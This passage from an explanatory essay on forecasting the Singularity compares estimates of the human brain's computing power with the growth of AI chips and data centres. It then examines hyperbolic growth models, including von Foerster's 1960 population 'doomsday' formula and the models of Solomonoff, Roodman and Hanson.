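Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the physical minimum. If that ratio held for the whole brain, 20 watts would be enough for only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second. This rough calculation suggests that brain tissue does not perform anything like 10²¹ operations per second. The seven-layer network is more likely an inefficient way to imitate a neuron.

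### Simulating a brain

In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing a simulated brain would need at different levels of detail. For each level they multiplied the number of things to keep track of, the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. To simulate the brain's metabolism, for example, they assumed 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations, 1,000 operations for each and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith and AI Impacts report these results:

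| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of whole groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² |
| Concentrations of the molecules used in metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the right level of detail to lie between individual spikes and metabolism, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that the participants were probably far from representative. He also found the 10¹⁸ figure inconsistent with the rest of the table, because 10¹⁵ synapses updated 1,000 times per second, with ten operations per update, should give 10¹⁹.

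Much of the gap between these figures and Carlsmith's own range comes from how often the simulation updates each synapse. Carlsmith counted operations only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once per second at an average synapse. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update may take several operations. Neuroscientists can have good reasons to simulate a brain this way, but a machine that only has to produce the same results could skip most of the updates. The level of detail matters even more. Henry Markram, who founded a project to simulate a rodent's brain, has estimated that a very detailed simulation of the human brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and that one that follows its molecules would take 4×10²⁹.

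A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without doing what a brain does. In 2005, Izhikevich ran a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, and it took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. Storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, more than he had, so his program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them.

Dettmers objected that simulations of this kind produce brain-like activity without showing what that activity is for. He thought a simulated visual system that could recognise pictures would be more informative. Chris Eliasmith has built simulations closer to this, in which simple spiking neurons recognise numbers and predict number sequences. His results support the view that simple neurons can perform useful tasks, though these tasks are a very small part of what people can do.

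The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that critics of the field can still complain that there is no convincing digital worm. A shortage of computing can't be the reason. Running the seven-layer network for all 302 neurons would take about 6×10¹² FLOP/s, and in 2020 a single chip costing about $10,000 could already perform about 10¹⁴. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the problem into two largely independent parts: scanning, which means reading out which neurons connect and how strongly, and functionalization, which means turning that information into a working model. The worm's map supplies part of the scan but not a working model.

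Recent work on emulation has not settled how much computing equals one human brain. Schons (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, updated Sandberg and Bostrom's survey to include better microscopes and modern machine learning, and counted fewer than 500 people working on brain emulation worldwide. A working simulation of a worm would do more to settle the question. Stephen Larson, who is working on such a simulation, told Carlsmith that success would put an upper limit on the detail needed, and that researchers could then simplify the model in a principled way.

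If the Singularity is defined by what machines can do, the relevant figure is the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is therefore a better choice than the higher estimates for simulating the brain.

| Method | Figure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's scaling from the retina | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | How much computing do efficient programs need to do the brain's tasks? |
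| Carlsmith's count of signals at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | How much computing is enough to do the brain's tasks by modelling its signals? |
| AI Impacts' count of communication | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s | How powerful is a typical computer that moves information as fast as the brain? |
| Dettmers's comparison with convolutional networks | 10²¹ FLOP/s | How much computing do neurons perform if their dendrites also process signals? |
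| Beniaguev and colleagues' network, scaled up to the whole brain | 2×10²¹ FLOP/s | How much computing is enough to predict every neuron to the millisecond? |
| Energy limit | At most 7×10²¹ bits erased per second | How much computing can the brain physically perform? |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of simulation | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s | How much computing does it take to simulate a brain at a chosen level of detail? |

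## When does machine computing overtake human brains?

An estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date only when it is compared with a particular amount of hardware. The comparison can be between one machine and one brain, $1,000 of hardware and one brain, or all the world's machines and all living brains. These thresholds are decades apart. One machine may have matched a brain as early as 2002, while $1,000 of hardware may not do so until the late 2040s.

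Carlsmith's range gives low, middle and high estimates of 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a single brain.

### One machine and one brain

The date when a single machine overtakes a human brain depends on what counts as a machine. Among scientific supercomputers, Japan's Earth Simulator passed the low estimate of the brain's computing power in 2002, Roadrunner at Los Alamos reached the middle estimate in 2008, and Summit at Oak Ridge passed the high one in 2018.

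Single chips took longer. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, using 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and did seventeen times as much computing per dollar. It was therefore about a hundred times as fast, which puts the P100 at about 2×10¹³. So a single chip passed the low estimate in 2016 and the middle estimate in 2022. Single-chip performance has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and at that rate Nvidia's chips would reach 10¹⁷ operations per second around 2030.

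*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes AI companies' systems of more than 100,000 chips, which use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, compares systems built from different chips by counting in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. By the end of 2025, a campus that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 10²¹ operations per second. If the whole campus counts as one machine, it matched even Dettmers's estimate for one brain, which is ten thousand times Carlsmith's high figure.

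### A thousand dollars and one brain

Using a fixed price, such as $1,000, avoids the question of what counts as one machine. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 at about $25,000, so in 2022 $1,000 bought a twenty-fifth of a chip, or about 8×10¹³ operations per second. In 2016, $1,000 bought about 3.5×10¹² operations per second on a P100. The low estimate lies between these two figures, and $1,000 of hardware probably passed it around 2018.

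The other two crossings have not happened yet. The performance per dollar of successive generations of AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. If this continues, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2031 and 10¹⁷ around 2048. Kurzweil now gives a doubling time of sixteen months, which would move these dates to 2027 and 2036.

Computing per dollar doubled faster than every 2.5 years between the P100 and the H100, but chip designers achieved part of this by using less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. The slower 2.5-year rate is therefore safer for forecasts. Even dates based on it are somewhat early, because the calculation includes only the cost of the chip and leaves out the server, the building and the electricity.

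### All machines and all brains

With about 8 billion people alive, all human brains together perform 8×10²² FLOP/s on the low estimate, 8×10²⁴ on the middle one and 8×10²⁶ on the high one. Matching them would take 40 million, 4 billion or 400 billion H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Data centres need time to install new chips, so only about 12 to 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million. Even all the chips sold could together perform only about 4×10²² operations per second, half of what the low estimate requires.

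The stock tripled during 2025, but growth seems to have slowed a little. Epoch AI finds that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, though these may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. These recent rates imply doubling roughly every nine months.

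At that pace, the chips sold reached 40 million H100-equivalents around September 2026, and the chips in operation should reach that number by early 2027. On the low estimate, AI hardware is overtaking all human brains combined at about the time writers first claimed that the Singularity had begun. The middle estimate puts the crossover in 2031 and the high estimate puts it in 2036.

The dates in this table are arithmetic from the figures above, not published forecasts, and those after 2026 assume that recent growth continues.

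| Threshold | Low: 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain | Middle: 10¹⁵ | High: 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest scientific supercomputer matches one brain | 2002 | 2008 | 2018 |
| One AI chip matches one brain | 2016 | 2022 | about 2030 |
| $1,000 of AI chips matches one brain | about 2018 | about 2031 | about 2048 |
| All AI chips sold match all brains | 2026 | 2031 | 2036 |

The last row leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so all machines combined may have passed the low estimate earlier. But it uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and chips run slower in real work.

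### How far an error moves the date

A simple rule shows how much these uncertainties matter. Suppose machines now perform *C* operations per second and this doubles every *D* years. After *t* years they perform *C* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to *B*, the computing of the brain or brains in question, and solving for *t* gives the time until the crossing:

*t* = *D* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

Here log₂ of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number. If the brain estimate *B* is *k* times larger, the crossing comes *D* × log₂(*k*) years later, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

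Carlsmith's low and high estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If computing doubles every year, the two estimates give dates about 13 years apart. If it doubles every nine months, the gap is ten years, as between 2026 and 2036 in the table. If it doubles every 2.5 years, the gap is 33 years. Even a large uncertainty about the brain can therefore be tolerable in a forecast if computing grows quickly.

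Errors in the estimates of machine computing follow the same rule. If chips achieve only a third of their peak speed in practice, the worldwide crossing comes about fourteen months later. Counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones makes the estimated date nine months later.

The rule takes the doubling time as given, and an error there can shift the date more. At the end of 2025, the stock of chips was 7.6 doublings short of the middle estimate for all human brains. It would reach that level in 2031 with the assumed doubling time of nine months, in 2033 if doubling took a year, and in 2041 if it took two years.

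The Singularity could be a period instead of a single date, starting when one chip matches one brain and ending when all AI chips match all brains. That gives 2016 to 2026 on the low estimate of the brain's computing power, 2022 to 2031 on the middle one and about 2030 to 2036 on the high one. A higher estimate delays both the start and the end, so the length changes by only about four years while the start moves by fourteen. These calculations don't show that the period is different in kind from the years around it, because chips get faster at much the same rate before, during and after it.

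### Whether computing can keep growing this fast

The later dates require an enormous amount of hardware. If the price of computing continues to halve every 2.5 years, 4 billion H100-equivalents would cost about $8 trillion in 2031. But Epoch AI expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70 per cent a year.

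The 400 billion that the high estimate requires would cost about $200 trillion in 2036, nearly twice current annual world output. They would also need about 15 terawatts of electricity, even if the energy efficiency of chips keeps doubling every 2.7 years. The world now generates about 3.5 terawatts on average.

If spending levelled off after 2026 and only the chips improved, the stock would reach the middle estimate around 2039 and the high one in the mid-2050s, assuming that no chips wear out. The leading AI companies have been quadrupling their computing power every year. Epoch AI argues that once they use most of the world's chips, they could keep up that pace only if total spending more than doubled annually, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The 2036 date likewise depends on an economic transformation to supply the computing power that is meant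 to mark such a transformation.

### Training runs and a human lifetime

The thresholds so far compare speeds, but a person also needs years of experience to become competent. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on the middle estimate a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 30. The comparable figure for an AI system is the number of operations its developers use to train it.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations. A human brain would perform that many in 500 lifetimes of thirty years on the middle estimate, or five on the high one. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. Counting back at that rate from Grok 4's release in 2025, they passed one lifetime's computation around 2021 on the middle estimate (10²⁴ operations) and around 2024 on the high one (10²⁶). At its peak speed, the Indiana campus could perform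 10²⁴ operations in about seventeen minutes.

This comparison favours the machine in one respect. Evolution shaped the newborn's brain through trial and error that a count of one person's operations leaves out. AI developers have to find a design themselves, and the figure for the final training run doesn't include most of their experiments. A crossing in 2021 therefore doesn't imply that a developer could have trained a machine equal to an adult that year, but it does make it harder to argue that a person learns more than a machine simply by doing more computing.

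### Whether hardware is enough

Even Kurzweil accepted that fast hardware is not enough, so people who date the Singularity from hardware need a reason to expect that software will soon follow.

Their best reason is that fast computers make experiments possible. A researcher whose machine is a thousand times too slow can't find out whether even a good idea for a program would work. Once computing is cheap, many people can test many ideas and let programs learn from examples instead of understanding every step themselves. Recent history supports this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* credits the growth of training with breakthroughs in chatbots, image generation and protein structure prediction.

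Kurzweil relied more on reverse engineering the brain. AI Impacts considers the speed of that work a key disagreement between him and critics such as Allen, and thinks settling it would require better measures of progress in neuroscience. The dispute matters less now that AI developers have made so much progress without copying the brain.

Sceptics can reply that machines have passed several of these thresholds without a Singularity. On the middle estimate, a supercomputer matched a brain in 2008 and a single chip did so in 2022. If brain equivalence marked the start of the Singularity, its effects should have been noticeable by 2009.

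Defenders can say that the brain estimate was too low. This was easy to believe when the fastest computers performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it gets harder each time computing speed doubles. A data centre can now perform 10²¹, so they have to either defend an estimate higher than Dettmers's or deny that a data centre is comparable to a brain. They have some grounds for denying it, since moving information between hundreds of thousands of chips takes far longer than moving it within one.

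Another explanation is cost. Roadrunner had a brain's worth of computing in 2008, but very few AI researchers could have used it for trial and error. This explains why there was no immediate effect, and it suggests that price matters more than record speed. But it doesn't justify waiting for the $1,000 threshold, because AI companies spend billions of dollars on computing and can make discoveries long before individuals can afford the same hardware.

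The reply that best fits the evidence is that a machine needs enough computing to learn, not only enough to run. Around 2021, the largest training runs began to use more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime, and capable software did follow, with OpenAI launching ChatGPT in 2022. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. However, defenders who choose this threshold now already know the results. They also haven't said how long software should take to follow, so almost any course of events would fit.

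Another problem with the worldwide threshold is that the chips in the total don't work together. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. Many of the other chips, including a large share of Meta's, recommend posts and advertisements. A total that includes advertising systems is a poor measure of how fast machines can make progress, even though human brains also spend much of their time on things other than science and engineering.

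The number of operations also doesn't measure how much useful work the chips do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold.

The Singularity could come before machines match the brain's computing, because Carlsmith estimated how much computing is enough, and an efficient program might need much less. Machines could also still fail to outpace people long after matching it. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a machine that has matched the brain's computing but still can't do what a person does lacks the right program or training, and more computing alone won't help.

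## Can a date be read from a curve that runs to infinity?

Kurzweil's 2045 and the dates for matching the brain all depend on a chosen threshold. A hyperbolic curve seems to avoid this choice because its formula reaches infinity at a specific time. In 1960, three researchers used such a curve to predict that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, so their forecast is a good test of the method.

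### How the formula gives a date

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity *x* grows by a higher percentage each year as it gets larger. The usual equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*^(1+*e*)

where *a* and *e* are positive constants. The percentage growth rate is proportional to *x*^*e*, so if *e* is 1, a quantity twice as large has twice the growth rate. If *e* were 0, growth would be exponential.

Integrating the equation gives the time *x* takes to rise from its starting value *x*₀ to any larger value:

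*t* = (*x*₀^(−*e*) − *x*^(−*e*)) / (*a* × *e*)

As *x* grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero. The time therefore never exceeds *T* = 1/(*a* × *e* × *x*₀^*e*), however large *x* becomes. The full solution is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*)^(1/*e*)

which reaches infinity at *t* = *T*.

Doubling times lead to the same result. Each doubling takes 2^(−*e*) times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−*e*). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses *e* = 0.39 as an illustration for AI systems that improve AI software. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next four take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the whole series takes 19 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the total is less than 17 months.

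The date depends heavily on *e*. In each row of this table, the quantity takes ten years to double for the first time.

| *e* | Second doubling takes | Infinity comes after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 34 years |
| 0.1 | 9.3 years | 149 years |
| 0.01 | 9.9 years | 1,448 years |
| 0 | 10 years | never |

An observer has to estimate *e* from how much the doubling time shrinks, and the shrinkage is easy to miss when *e* is small. Li and colleagues show that if *e* might be very close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even if the observer is certain that *e* is positive.

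Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity whose yearly increase is proportional to *x* × log *x*. This produces the double exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred, so evidence of shrinking doubling times is not enough to give a date.

### The population formula of 1960

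Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published the population forecast in the journal *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. The three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years and obtained

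*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. In this formula *e* is almost exactly 1, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the implied doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, but the exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

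*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* lists the years in which the population passed each billion. These can be compared with the formula's predictions, which are for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
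| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | about 7.8 billion |

The figure for 2020 is an interpolation between 6 billion in 1999 and the 8.3 billion that RedState's *Scientist in 1960 Said the World Would End Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) gives for today.

The forecast did well for about thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, although IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993.

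The pattern had broken much earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula implied only 1.7 per cent for 1968, so the population was then growing faster than predicted. But the formula's rate kept rising, to 2.1 per cent by 1980, 3 per cent by 1993 and more than 15 per cent by 2020. This difference in growth rates took about 25 years to erase the population's lead over the forecast. A comparison of totals alone would therefore have suggested in the 1980s that the forecast was still on course, although the acceleration it depended on had already ended.

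### Why population stopped accelerating

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a larger and more capable population would always grow faster. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had been growing because medicine, sanitation and better food production kept more children alive, not because people were having more babies. As child mortality fell, families chose to have fewer children, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses this demographic transition to explain why growth accelerated for most of the last 10,000 years but has been steady in the richest countries for the last 150 years. Greater output used to lead to more people, who produced more ideas and more output, but this feedback loop ended once richer people began to have smaller families.

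Since 1974 the world has added a billion people roughly every twelve years, so its population has grown almost linearly. Two thousand years of data gave no sign of this change because nothing like it had happened before. The margin of five and a half years covered errors in the population estimates, but not the possibility that the equation would stop applying.

Even within the model, the data didn't determine the date very precisely. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well if the exponent in the formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

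Most articles marking the date in November 2026 treated it as a failed prophecy. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) described the model as exponential, though an exponential model could not have given a date. It also reported the historian Alan MacEachern's view that von Foerster's calculations were for a time more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, objected that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he never believed in a doomsday in 2026. The paper supports Rocha's reading. After warning that our descendants would be "squeezed to death", it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly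 less than half what it was in 1960.

### Solomonoff's artificial scientists

A similar loop might work for machines, which don't choose to have smaller families. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when AI systems could do the work of computer scientists. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community alone equal to 1. He let *x* stand for the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial scientists. His two equations were

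d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

The first means that cheaper computing buys more artificial scientists. The second means that more scientists make computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set *A* to 0.1733, so that the human community alone would halve the price of computing every four years. Combining the equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A* × (*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The community's growth depends on the square of its size, which gives the hyperbolic equation with *e* = 1 and an added constant. For any positive *R*, the community's size becomes infinite at a finite time. Solomonoff puts that time at 4.62 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has (*R* = 1). With a tenth of that spending it is 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it is 21.51.

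To turn this into a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would fall a thousandfold in 40 years. By 2025, 10,000 such machines, enough to match the human community, would cost $100 million. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the curve would reach infinity in about eleven years, or around 2036. The date also depends on someone having already written the software, and Solomonoff thought that even the general theory behind it might take from one to fifty years.

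Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity, so he used a finite target, a scientific community 100 times as large as the human one, which he thought very likely within the eleven years. In his model, the community reaches 10 times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity, 100 times about six weeks before, and 1,000 times about four days before. The main advantage of a hyperbola over an exponential for dating the Singularity is that the date depends much less on the target chosen. Changing Solomonoff's target tenfold or hundredfold moves his date very little, while choosing a millionfold instead of a billionfold threshold moved Kurzweil's by years.

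The advantage lasts only as long as the equations remain accurate. Once the community is 100 times its original size, they require the price of computing to halve every two weeks. It takes far longer than that to design a new chip and build the factory to make it, however many scientists are working on it.

### Why a delay prevents infinity

Ord generalizes this difficulty. Every feedback loop takes some time to complete a round, which he calls its generation time. In the simplest version of Solomonoff's idea, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year, because the artificial researchers run twice as fast after each doubling. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years. But if a round can never take less than some minimum time, such as a month, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so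 the total stays finite.

The generation time must therefore fall towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on never total more than two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also get shorter, but their total grows without limit, so they give no date even if each round multiplies ability by an enormous factor. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with different equations, in which any fixed delay in putting improvements to use prevents an infinity.

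This objection applies to the 1960 forecast too. For the population to double in six months at the end of 2025, every woman and girl alive would have had to have two babies in that time. So it was clear even before birth rates fell that the formula would fail before its final years.

Ord's result doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Even with a fixed generation time, growth can be much faster than exponential, and such a curve may look the same as a hyperbola for most of its course. But the result removes the particular date at which growth would become infinite, so a forecaster again has to choose a threshold.

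### Roodman's fit to world output

Roodman applied the hyperbolic idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The earliest figure is a guess based on four million people living on $400 a year each.

David Roodman used an equation in which growth can rise with the size of the economy, and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He fitted it to the data and simulated 10,000 possible histories. The shocks changed the timing so much that one simulated economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. Starting from the actual output of 2019, he found a median date of 2047 for infinity, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the same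 model gives a 50 per cent chance of annual growth reaching 30 per cent by 2043, so here too a finite threshold falls only a few years before infinity.

Roodman calculated that the chance of the economy never exploding was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure is meaningful only if his equation is right, and his range of dates also excludes any doubt about the equation's form. He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and predicting the next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90 per cent of the simulations, while the four values since 1990 were all low. These runs of errors in the same direction suggest that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than a hyperbola implies. Separate growth modes, which are long eras with a roughly steady doubling time, fit this pattern better than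 one smooth curve does.

A close fit is weak evidence for a date. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world output from the year 1 to 1973 and accounts for 99.56 per cent of the variation. That curve becomes infinite in 1987. A different hyperbolic formula fits the same data better, and Roodman's model becomes infinite sixty years later.

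Roodman did not predict an infinite economy in 2047. He argued that because real innovations take time to spread, output cannot become infinite but can still become extremely large, and he thought AI was the most plausible cause. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is unstable in the long term and could go sharply up or down. Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median of 2047 and again stresses instability. Instability is a reasonable lesson to draw from the model, but it concerns how wide the range of futures is rather than what will happen in a given year.

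### Fitting one date to several measures of AI

In a half-joking exercise, Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), the same method gives a date from measures of AI. The five measures are scores on a knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a language model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI systems unexpectedly. For each measure, Pedersen used the formula

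*y* = *k*/(*t*ₛ − *t*) + *c*

Each measure has its own *k* and *c*, because test scores and prices have different scales, but all five share *t*ₛ, the date when the curves reach infinity. For any trial value of *t*ₛ, ordinary regression finds the best *k* and *c*. A natural way to estimate *t*ₛ is then to try many dates and keep the one with the smallest total error.

This step failed because the best-fitting date was always the latest one Pedersen allowed. When *t*ₛ is very far away, the hyperbola is almost straight over the range of the data. If the data lie close to a straight line, moving *t*ₛ further away keeps improving the fit, so the limit of the search determines the date.

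Pedersen looked for a finite best date in each series separately. Only the count of papers about emergence had one, a Tuesday in 2034. Removing that series moved the date back to the edge of the search range, while removing any of the others changed nothing. Correcting three wrong test scores also did not change the date.

The other four measures were unlikely to give a date. A test score or a share of code can't exceed 100 per cent, so those curves have to flatten. The share of code also had only two data points, which a hyperbola of this form can fit perfectly. Pedersen took the logarithm of the price measure before fitting it, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line. The exercise therefore doesn't show that machines are improving at a constant rate. The only measure heading for infinity was researchers' interest in AI, which might rise before, during or long after any change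 in the machines, or without one.

Choosing the only series that gives a date also fits the criterion to the result. With enough measures, one will probably curve upwards by chance.

Better data would help, but perhaps not soon enough to be useful. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. With *e* = 0.39, improvements of 10 per cent each and a 5 per cent error rate, their approximation gives about 29 improvements. By then ability has grown sixteenfold, and on the smooth curve about two thirds of the time before the curve reaches infinity has passed. The calculation assumes that the observer sees every improvement, though real observers see only product releases and papers. It also assumes that the observer already knows both rates being compared.

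### Turning points in history

Alexander Panov, Theodore Modis and Andrey Korotayev used lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation instead of a measured quantity. If the gaps between successive events shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite time, as shrinking doubling times do, so the events converge on a date.

Modis has criticised how people choose such events. The compiler has to judge what counts as a turning point, including whether the printing press is one event and whether the computer and the internet are two. Recent events are better documented and seem more important to people who lived through them. The events on a list can therefore cluster near the present because of when someone compiled it, and a historian in 1900 might well have found a series that converged in the early twentieth century.

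Korotayev interprets the date he finds as the point where acceleration ends and the pace of change begins to slow, and he does not expect an infinity there. The Singularity would then be the middle of a transition, like the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve.

A transition at the fitted date is more plausible than an infinity, but it doesn't follow from the formula. A real quantity can't become infinite, so one that follows a hyperbola has to leave it before the date of the infinity. If the fit is right, acceleration must therefore end before that date, possibly long before. Von Foerster's formula gives a date of 2026, but population growth peaked 58 years earlier. If population went through a transition of Korotayev's kind, its middle was in the 1960s.

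### What the date can mean

It is safest to read such a date as a deadline. If the hyperbola describes the past correctly and continues to hold for a while, something must still interrupt it before that date. The interruption may be a slowdown, a collapse or a limit on how short the generation time can get, and the date can't be used to tell which. In 1960 the deadline was 66 years away, but growth departed from the curve after eight years.

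Even with a date for the infinity, dating the start of a transition period requires choosing a growth rate at which it begins. On a hyperbola, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so it rises tenfold between 1,000 and 100 years before the infinity, and tenfold again between 100 and 10 years before. When Roodman drew his graph with those intervals equally spaced, the history of world output became nearly a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions were only small deviations from it.

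## Can economic growth mark the start and the end?

A curve fitted to world output gives at best a deadline. It is simpler to choose a growth rate that would count as a Singularity and wait for the economy to reach it. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues for this measure on the grounds that smarter people and machines matter for what they get done. If they work faster or at lower cost, total output should grow faster. The measure doesn't require defining intelligence or deciding whether it belongs to a machine or to a person with a search engine, and improvements too small to affect total output don't count.

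Output can be a misleading marker, though, because growth can jump when a country recovers from a war or a pandemic, without any advance in machines. Machines could also make science move too fast for people to follow, years before factories, hospitals and building sites produced much more.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for earlier jumps in the growth rate. He treated history as a series of growth modes, or eras of steady doubling, each faster than the last. His 2000 revision used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, since consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for the earliest dates with newer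 estimates, and based the earliest one on genetic evidence that about ten thousand people were alive at the time.

Hanson fitted two models to these data. The first adds up four exponential terms. A fast-growing term can start out tiny, but it eventually becomes larger than all the slower ones. The second model has three terms and combines each pair, *x* and *y*, with the formula

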